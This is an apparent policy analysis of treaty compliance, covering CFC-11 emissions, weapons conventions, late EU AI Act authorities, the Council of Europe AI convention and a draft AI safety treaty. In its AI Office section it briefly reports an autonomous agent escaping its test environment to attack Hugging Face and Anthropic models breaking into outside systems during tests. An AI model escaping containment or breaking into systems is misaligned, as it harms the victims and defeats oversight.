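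In 2018 a team led by the American scientist Stephen Montzka reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed after 2012. The simplest explanation was that somebody had begun to release about 13,000 tonnes more a year. Global figures could not show where the extra emissions came from, so Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. When a station recorded a spike, they used computer models and weather data to work out where the polluted air had come from (Dialogue Earth).

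Emissions of CFC-11 from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. In the models, the increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the source of the rest of the global rise because many industrial regions have no monitoring station close enough to detect their emissions. They considered new production the likely cause, and journalists and campaigners had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas.

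Nothing in this evidence suggests that the Chinese government ordered the production. According to The Conversation (2019), its authorities had been finding and closing illegal plants for several years, but evidently not enough of them. The invented labour ministry risks the same failure of practical compliance with its power presses, although instruments in another country could not detect an unguarded press.

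Emissions then fell quickly, to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below the 7,200 of the years before the rise. The publicity probably helped, but earlier Chinese enforcement may also have contributed. Emissions of two related gases had started to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018, perhaps before Montzka's team published.

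Some effects of the breach continued after it ended. Foam releases the gas slowly, and by 2019 eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas than before, most of it probably from the illegal production. Even so, the scientists who measured the decline think the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses later measurements from the stations to estimate that the region still released about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another controlled gas. This is weaker evidence of a breach because the Montreal Protocol lets factories use carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals. Some of the gas may escape from these legal plants, and the measurements cannot distinguish it from gas released by factories without a permit.

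### National laws on biological and other weapons

Weapons treaties also depend on governments to control private conduct. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials used to make them.

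It is hard to say how many countries have done this. About 185 of the 193 UN members, or 96%, have sent the resolution's oversight committee at least one report, but a report may describe a law that covers only part of what the resolution requires. The committee also records each country's measures in a table with several hundred entries, but says the table is not a test of compliance. No international body certifies national laws under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's members have agreed to exchange yearly forms, one of which covers legislation, but only about half send any.

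Neither set of records shows whether anyone inspects laboratories or prosecutes offenders. Even a complete set of laws would not have prevented the Soviet, Iraqi or Syrian breaches, because a law against private weapons-making does little to restrain a government that makes the weapons itself. Such laws matter more in cases like CFC-11, where the offenders were firms.

### Agreements that members largely kept

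Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention looks much better across the whole membership. Eight countries, including Syria, declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. In *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, Britain's representative, Roper, welcomed the completion of this work in 2023. The convention set a deadline of 2007 and allowed extensions to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Judged only by deadlines, both countries did badly, but each spent years and a great deal of money destroying weapons it could have kept. The United States did so even though it had written exemptions into its inspection law, which shows that a state can weaken one part of a treaty and carry out another in full.

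The total of chemical weapons destroyed under the Chemical Weapons Convention covers only weapons that states have declared. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile. Russia denied the accusation.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also made large cuts to their long-range nuclear weapons under the START treaties, and inspected each other's bases to verify the cuts. They settled disputes under the first treaty through a joint commission. Russia halted inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but without inspections neither could fully confirm that the other did. The treaty expired in February 2026.

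Famous violations are a biased sample. A country that destroys its weapons on schedule attracts little attention, so a list of notorious cases exaggerates how often states cheat. The list also omits undiscovered breaches, which biases it the other way. The exposure times given above, which average about ten years, likewise cover only discovered breaches, and the best-hidden breaches may last much longer.

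The three weapons cases are also unusual in that outsiders learned the full extent of each programme, as far as they ever did, only after the government responsible had collapsed or lost a war. A stable government that has broken a treaty may never have to open its files. A clean record is evidence of compliance only if other members have a realistic chance of detecting a breach, and often they do not. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight of any kind.

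## National implementation of the AI rules already adopted

The EU's AI Act provides for supervision, which many arms control agreements do not. But in November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline for naming the national authorities that supervise AI systems, 16 of the 27 member states had not finished doing so. An office in Brussels is responsible for the most powerful AI models, so the delay does not mean that nobody supervises those models in these countries.

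### Who supervises what

The AI Act is a regulation, so its rules apply without transposition into national law. It distinguishes AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and are built into many systems by companies. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 as examples. The Act bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems heavily and requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and adopt a copyright policy. If a model may pose "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks, its developer must also evaluate it and address those risks.

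The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes how the work has been divided since August 2026.

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission |
| Systems from the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines | The AI Office |
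| Most other AI systems | National authorities |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

Suppose a Belgian firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model. The AI Office can demand documents about the model even though Belgium has not named an AI authority. But a rejected applicant who thinks the tool used a banned technique has no such authority in Belgium to complain to. She might still try the data protection authority or a court.

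Delays in setting up national authorities can still indirectly affect the supervision of frontier models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official as saying that the AI Office would follow concerns raised by national regulators, among other sources. A country without a regulator can't raise concerns this way.

### Naming the national authorities

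Each government must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale and can fine the companies responsible. It must also name a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that test certain high-risk systems before sale. The deadline for both was 2 August 2025. Three months earlier, a Euronews round-up by Kroet (2025) found that in at least half of the member states it was still unclear which authority would be named. Kroet also noted that each country needed a law to set penalties and give the authority its powers, so naming an authority without passing such a law would be a clear case of nominal implementation.

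A month after the deadline, ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) counted seven countries on the public list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. By March 2026 there were eight, according to Marcelin. The list still had eight countries in April and marked three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

In June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps its own tracker, counted nine countries with both kinds of authority. The latest count comes from a November 2026 Politico report, which the Greek news site ot.gr relayed. The Commission confirmed the report's figures.

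| Date | Whose count | Finished | Provisional or partial | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | European Commission | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| November 2026 | European Commission, through Politico | 11 | 10 | 6 |

The rows count slightly different things. The April list shows only each country's contact point, which is the market surveillance authority that deals with Brussels. The June tracker counts a country as finished only if it has both kinds of authority, but gives partial credit for a draft law or an announcement. The eleven countries in the last row are counted as finished only because the November report did not describe them as late. The table therefore cannot show exactly how fast governments moved, but it leaves little doubt that most were more than a year late.

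The June tracker lists Hungary as complete, because a 2025 government decree made the minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority and gave the notifying role to the existing accreditation authority. But in November Hungary was among the six countries with no authority, along with Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovakia. Neither the tracker nor ot.gr explains the difference.

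Hungary may have named its authorities without the Commission having received or accepted the notification, which is a separate step. Viola, the Commission's top official for digital policy, asked governments in a letter for a full list of authorities, the identity of the contact point and the scope of each authority's powers. The Commission's April list also left Denmark, Finland and Malta blank, although the tracker counts all three as complete and the Danish law had been in force since August 2025. Evidently the list lagged behind national law, or the Commission applied a stricter test.

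The Commission may also have doubted that a minister could be independent, as the Act requires of these authorities. But the same April list included an Irish minister as a contact point, so naming a minister cannot by itself have been the obstacle. Hungary may also have changed its arrangements after June. Without the correspondence between Hungary and the Commission, one can say only that Hungary had a legal act on paper and the Commission did not count it.

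The Commission says it may open an infringement procedure against a country that names no market surveillance authority. According to ot.gr, the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wrote to ask for formal proceedings against the late governments. The Commission had probably not opened any by early November, at least against most of the 16, since he would otherwise have had little reason to ask.

### The postponed duties

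In 2026 the EU also postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Most of these rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. An amending law, often called the AI Omnibus, moved that date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machines. The same law added bans, for example on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

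Counting both the change to the high-risk duties and the missing authorities as "delay" confuses a lawful change in an obligation with a failure to meet one. A hospital or bank that does not yet meet the high-risk duties is breaking no rule, because the EU's legislators changed the rule through their normal procedure. But a government that still has no market surveillance authority is in breach, because the amendment did not change the August 2025 deadline.

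The postponement made the breach less harmful because it delayed much of the missing authorities' work by sixteen months, although the bans and transparency rules still need to be enforced. It also gives late governments time to catch up, since an authority that opens in mid-2027 could be ready before most high-risk duties apply. Whether the postponement was sensible or simply rewarded lateness depends on how governments use the extra time.

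### Why so many governments were late

Domestic politics explains some of the delay. Germany elected a new parliament in February 2025, and the new government took office in May, less than three months before the deadline. The ministry consulted the federal states on a draft act dated 11 September 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog. The cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026, and in June both houses of parliament still had to pass it. In Bulgaria, the newspaper Standart blames the delay on years of political infighting.

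Neither federalism nor weak administration explains much. Of the six countries with no authority in November, only Austria and Belgium are federations. Sweden and the Netherlands have capable civil services, but both had only proposals in June.

The changing timetable is a better excuse, but only a partial one. In June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not rule out postponing parts of the Act, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. That September, 31 civil-society groups complained in EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025) that governments were missing deadlines while the Commission "cheers them on". A Commission official denied that there would be a general moratorium, but in November the Commission proposed the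 amendments. These also moved some systems from national supervision to the AI Office, so a ministry could not be sure how much work its new authority would have. Króliński's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* describes Poland as building an entirely new regulator while EU lawmakers were amending the law it would enforce.

But Kroet found half of the countries undecided in May 2025, before Virkkunen's remark. Uncertainty about the amendments may explain why governments remained behind schedule, but it cannot be the main reason they fell behind. A government could also have named an existing agency and adjusted its staff later, as several did.

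Hungary offers the best evidence of a motive for evasion. The civil-society groups pointed to a new Hungarian law that allows the police to use facial recognition at Pride events, which legal experts say the AI Act prohibits. A government that wants to use a banned technique gains from having no independent authority to stop it. This motive is a reason to suspect evasion but doesn't prove it, and the same suspicion would apply to a government that named an authority under its own control.

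Most of the late countries seem to have given the Act low priority rather than boycotted it, since they completed an easier requirement. By November 2024, governments also had to identify the bodies that protect fundamental rights. MLex's *Several EU countries missed deadline to set up AI fundamental rights supervisors* reported that several were late with this too, but all 27 had done it by June 2026. Austria listed 19 such bodies and Belgium 20, though neither had a market surveillance authority. Listing existing ombudsmen and equality bodies takes little work, while a new enforcement role usually needs a statute, money and a decision about which ministry controls it.

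Governments were also late where they stood to gain. According to ot.gr, the agency running a €30 billion programme for AI computing centres postponed its deadline for a second time so that member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Countries seem to have had little reason to evade a scheme that could bring them a data centre. The Commission had apparently punished nobody for lacking an AI authority, so a busy minister lost little by leaving the bill until the next year. Neglect can explain most of the delay, and evasion may explain some of it.

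Two decades ago, Falkner derived a set of groups from labour directives. The table applies them to the June tracker, with an unexpected result.

| Falkner's group | Countries with both AI authorities in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Law observance | 2 of 3 (Denmark, Finland) |
| Domestic politics | 0 of 5 |
| Transposition neglect | 0 of 4 |
| Dead letters | 4 of 6 (Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovenia) |

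Four of the nine countries that had finished the formal step belong to the group that, in Falkner's research, passed laws and then applied them poorly. The number of named authorities may therefore be a poor predictor of where enforcement will be strongest. The overlap does not vindicate the theory, because the numbers are tiny and AI is not labour law.

Data protection shows that enforcement can be uneven even when every country has a regulator. In 2024 the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines under EU data protection law, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each, according to *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026). These totals exaggerate the differences, because large countries have more companies to fine and regulators can get results without fines. But population alone cannot explain why Spain issued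 so many more fines than the countries that issued the fewest.

### The AI Office and its first requests

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to investigate developers, demand access to their models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The AI Office's staff is small for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 people in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that would use the new powers has 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The AI Office has fewer firms to watch than a national inspectorate, however. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares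 that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This is probably the only way about 35 people could do the job.

Events soon tested it. In July 2026, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

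The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office's compliance team has about as many people. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, a Commission spokesman said that such requests come before any formal investigation.

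In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents. The argument that it did not, set out in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, is that the Act covers models on the market and these were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

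This is the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. If the lawyers are right, a developer could avoid the Act's duties for a model that it tests privately, however much damage the model does. The Commission reads the Act as covering the damage, but only after the model has got out. Either way, the Act would give the AI Office little power over the test that went wrong. The two companies, unlike Meta, had signed a voluntary code of practice under the Act, which may make them more willing to answer.

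By late November the Commission was still collecting information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Three organisations, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Commission was much quicker to question the companies than to pursue the governments. It has not yet shown what it will do if a company's answers are unsatisfactory.

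### The Council of Europe convention

The AI Act binds only the EU. The first legally binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. The convention covers AI's effects on the three areas named in its title and does not set limits on frontier models.

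By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. They include Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced. The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU's 27 members are not listed separately because the EU signed for matters within its powers.

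The convention was therefore not in force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. If four states meeting this condition ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

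Two years without a single ratification by a state is weak evidence that the signatures were empty, since many parliaments take that long over a treaty. The American case is clearer, and ratification there looks unlikely for now. The Biden administration signed on the first day, but its successor opposes international regulation of AI, as Virkkunen acknowledges in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

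Even a state that ratifies the convention has a wide choice in how it regulates private companies. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, Article 3 requires a state to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice, and three had done so by October.

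| Party | Choice on private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | Apply the convention's principles and obligations |
| European Union | Apply them by means of the AI Act |
| Ukraine | Take other appropriate measures |

The treaty offers the option Ukraine chose, so the choice is not a reservation, and Ukraine can still write strict rules. But its declaration doesn't say what the measures will be. Another government could choose the same option and then publish voluntary guidelines, and the other parties would have to argue about whether guidelines are "appropriate". By including this option, the negotiators had already narrowed the treaty's obligations in part, which a state would otherwise do through a reservation or a national law.

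The EU's choice has a different weakness. If the EU carries out the convention through the AI Act, amending the Act also changes how it carries out the convention. The EU signed the convention before it postponed the Act's high-risk duties, and ratified it in the same year as the postponement. The postponement does not breach the convention, which is not in force and sets no date for those duties. But the content of the EU's promise may change through a legislative process in which the other parties have no vote.

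Article 3 also excludes national defence entirely. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. If police scan a crowd with facial recognition and cite national security, an outsider may be unable to learn whether the purpose was counter-terrorism or identifying protesters. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because it also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

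The convention similarly does not cover research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If an agent escaped a test and broke into other people's computers, a government could reasonably argue either way about whether that exception applied.

Each party to the convention must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. No report is due until the convention enters into force. Governments will describe their own measures, as health ministries do under the International Health Regulations, and the convention has no court or inspectors to check them. However, each party is to set up or designate an independent national body to oversee compliance. The EU would presumably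 rely partly on the authorities that 16 of its members had not finished naming.

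## How a binding AI safety agreement could be weakened at national level

No binding international agreement limiting frontier AI models was in force in early December 2026, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI sets no such limits. How national governments would implement such an agreement therefore has to be inferred from their record in other fields and from the draft treaties that campaigners have published.

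### Diplomacy in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA, which the US government funds, reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Its scope is also unclear. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI system that chose the target of one small strike by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second, which covers only major operations.

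TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. China's state news agency reported that Xi had spoken more generally of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Either government could claim to keep the understanding without changing what its forces do.

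In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on 21 November to spend two more years, until 2028, on a possible accord on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Most parties wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed it. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement, as Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* explains. A binding protocol remains possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will recommend the accord's legal form, and that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

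Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. It would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop it within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December.

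Trump may be open to a bargain with China on AI, but not to a UN body. He told Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in China, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The two governments had agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

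### The duties in one draft treaty

None of these talks has produced a text with duties that a government could carry out well or badly. Campaigners have written one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. The draft is far stricter than anything governments are discussing, but it is specific enough to show where national implementation could fail.

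The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to oversee it. Governments would have to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and report planned runs above 10²² to ISIA in advance. The other duties mostly concern chips. The draft measures computing capacity in units of one H100, a powerful Nvidia AI processor, and requires governments to register any group of connected chips with a capacity above 16 units. The table lists the main duties, with invented examples of how a government could weaken each one.

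| Duty | Late | Narrowed | Not applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban large training runs and report medium-sized ones | Parliament passes the ban after developers have trained another generation of models | The law covers companies but not military laboratories | The regulator accepts developers' own figures for the size of their runs |
| Move chip clusters to declared sites and register them within 120 days | The ministry is still looking for clusters a year later | The law covers only clusters of more than 1,000 chips | Nobody compares the register with sales records |
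| Track new chips from the factory, and seek ISIA's approval for sales | Exports continue while officials draft the licensing rules | The law covers chips but not the machines that make them | Customs officers accept false destinations |
| Admit inspectors continuously to declared sites, and within 24 hours to suspected ones | Inspectors wait months for security clearance | A minister may refuse an inspection on grounds of national security | Operators let inspectors in but withhold the computer logs |
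| Set up an agency to control AI research and penalise banned work | The agency opens two years after the treaty takes effect | The law exempts universities | The agency has no staff who can recognise banned work |
| Protect people who report violations | Parliament postpones the law | The law protects employees but not contractors | Developers sue former staff for breach of secrecy, and the cases drag on for years |

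Several of these ways to weaken an agreement have close precedents. The American chemical weapons law includes a power to refuse an inspection, and Poland, Germany and Luxembourg paid fines for passing whistleblower laws late. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention exclude military uses. The draft treaty has no such exemption, but it requires ISIA to consider a site's national security sensitivity when deciding how to check it. A defence ministry could cite that clause to justify lighter checks.

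The draft sets no separate deadline for creating the research agency. Most EU governments missed the deadline for naming their AI authorities, so governments would probably be no more prompt in creating an agency when there is no deadline.

### How much a threshold could exclude

Suppose a government registers only clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, on the grounds that smaller ones belong to universities and start-ups. The draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit on training, which is presumably why the draft exempts clusters of that size. An unregistered cluster of 1,000 would take about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed.

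According to the draft, 16 of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. A medium-sized company could therefore break the treaty's central ban within a month, using equipment that the national law did not require anyone to register. If large data centres held most of the country's chips, the minister could still truthfully report that the register covered nearly all of them.

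A government could also weaken the ban through how it counts training runs. The draft's limit is lower for post-training (further training of an existing model), at 10²³ operations. Ten rounds of 9 × 10²² operations would each stay within this limit but together total nine times the limit. The draft is unclear on whether such rounds count as one run. A regulator could in good faith treat them as separate runs, as in the ambiguous cases that Chayes and Chayes describe.

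A national law can also become too narrow after parliament has passed it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the draft agreement lets ISIA's director-general lower the limits on computing power immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless ISIA's executive council approves it. But in a dualist country such as Britain, a statute that contains the old limit would still permit training runs above the new one until Parliament amended it. Legislators could avoid this by writing the law to refer to whatever limit ISIA has set, though some might refuse to let a foreign official change what counts as an offence at home.

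Research is even harder to control by national law, because an improved training method can spread in a published paper. The draft would require governments to ban some of this research, including its publication. In the United States, a ban on publication could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. The drafters mention a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Congress might exempt publications because its lawyers sincerely expected to lose in court, but the exemption would still remove much of the ban's effect.

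### What fifteen months of delay could mean

The power presses in the invented example did not become more dangerous during the eighteen-month delay. AI systems, however, are changing quickly, so a late law may have to cover more capable systems than its drafters had in mind.

The EU's experience gives a realistic length for the delay. Governments had to name their AI authorities by 2 August 2025, and 16 of the 27 had not finished by 9 November 2026, just over 15 months later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person, has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued throughout the delay, the growth would be:

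2^(15.2 ÷ 4) = 2^3.8 ≈ 14

A developer whose best model could manage two-hour tasks at the deadline would have one that could manage 28-hour tasks by November. With a doubling time of seven months, the figure would be about nine hours, so the result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

The upper end of this trend is hard to check. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the example uses a result of 28 hours. A model that can complete longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. The calculation shows how far the technology could advance during an ordinary administrative delay. It does not measure any harm caused by the late EU authorities, which were not responsible for frontier models.

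The draft treaty sets a 120-day deadline for registering chips, which is enough time for about one doubling at the four-month rate. The United States declared its chemical plants three years late. A delay that long would allow nine doublings, or 512-fold growth, though a figure that large is reason to doubt that the trend can be extended that far.

The harm from delay also depends on which country is late. If the countries with leading AI developers stopped large training runs on time, progress would slow, and a late law in a country without such developers would do little harm unless developers moved there. If either the United States or China were late, most of the progress could continue, and the other would have a strong reason to delay too.

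### Joining for the chips

The draft gives governments a strong reason to join, because members could buy AI chips under ISIA's supervision, while exports to non-members would face a presumption of refusal. As in the earlier cost-benefit model, however, this incentive would lead governments to join but not to implement the treaty unless the expected penalty for failing to do so is also high. A country that wants chips for its hospitals and banks might ratify the treaty, name an existing ministry as its research agency and do nothing more.

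Some governments may see a binding AI safety agreement as a way to exclude them. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries had asked during the Compact's negotiations whether talk of "safety" was a way to block their access to AI. She now sees more agreement on the need to discuss safety. But officials who see a rule as a barrier put up by richer countries are unlikely to spend much of their budget enforcing it.

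Chips that a country imports would be easier to track than chips it makes itself, because the exporting country would also have a record of them. A government that depends on imports would therefore be more likely to be caught cheating, and it would also have more to lose. This could change as the country builds its own chip industry. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

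A government leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. This should discourage countries from leaving to race ahead in AI development, but it also gives a new government that dislikes the treaty a reason to remain a member on paper and let inspections lapse.

### Local officials and regulators in China

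Another plan, *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators would license smaller ones, and could stop training runs and revoke licences. Under the plan, these regulators should have "adequate independence from political decision-making".

A requirement for regulators to be independent fits China's political system badly, because regulators there work under ministries that the Communist Party leads. A regulator that discovered a violation might have to report it to officials who favour the company responsible. It could start by overlooking a small under-reported training run and end up hiding much larger ones. China could create a regulator that was independent on paper, but this would only be another nominal step.

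Even if Beijing sincerely wants to enforce a treaty, it may leave much of the work to provincial and city officials, whose careers benefit from investment and growth. If a poorer province is proud of an AI developer, its officials have reason to delay inspections or help the firm with its paperwork. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed local officials. The illegal CFC-11 emissions came mainly from the same two provinces.

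The air-pollution case also suggests a remedy, since enforcement improved once central inspectors took over. Chinese civil nuclear power suggests another. Its regulators are not politically independent either, but they are technically competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects facilities in the country. A treaty might therefore do better to require outside checks on a regulator's work than to require independence that the government will not grant. This is promising, but a civil power station is a declared site that the government wants to run safely, whereas a secret training run would be undeclared and the people required to report it would want to hide it.

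The same applies outside China. Regions in many countries compete for data centres, and a mayor or state governor who has just attracted one is unlikely to want it switched off.

### Would China cheat while the United States obeyed?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect an AI treaty to restrain the United States but not China. They argue that American companies would mostly obey because American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese government would make sure its own companies did not. They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They put the chance that any treaty would limit the leading work of autocratic governments at "essentially zero", and want the United States to deny China chips and move as fast as it can.

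The Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence for part of this, since a country with independent courts and newspapers would find it harder to hide anything so large. But the draft AI treaty, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, provides for inspections, so Iraq's hidden nuclear programme is a closer comparison. Versailles was a different kind of failure. As Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act, so better detection would not have helped.

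The oversized carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the exemptions in the chemical weapons law are evidence against the claim that American institutions prevented any cheating while arms agreements were in effect. The exemptions show that a country can have the rule of law at home and still breach international law. However, the United States did destroy all its declared chemical weapons, so the exemptions do not show that it would ignore an AI treaty.

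The argument holds only in that others could detect an American breach more easily than a Chinese one. Anyone can read an American statute that narrows a treaty, and other governments can object to it or copy it. A secret Chinese instruction to ignore a training limit might go undetected for years. Dodge and Hochberg offer little evidence that China has any such plan, beyond its record on trade and its rivalry with the United States. They also stress China's dependence on foreign chips, which would make such a plan harder to carry out.

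### Few developers and large data centres

Dodge and Hochberg also consider AI impossible to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change in a stockpile that inspectors could check. This is a sound objection to a treaty that tries to regulate how people use models, but a much weaker one to limits on training, which takes place on physical chips that can be counted. Their own proposal, strict export controls, depends on governments being able to track those chips.

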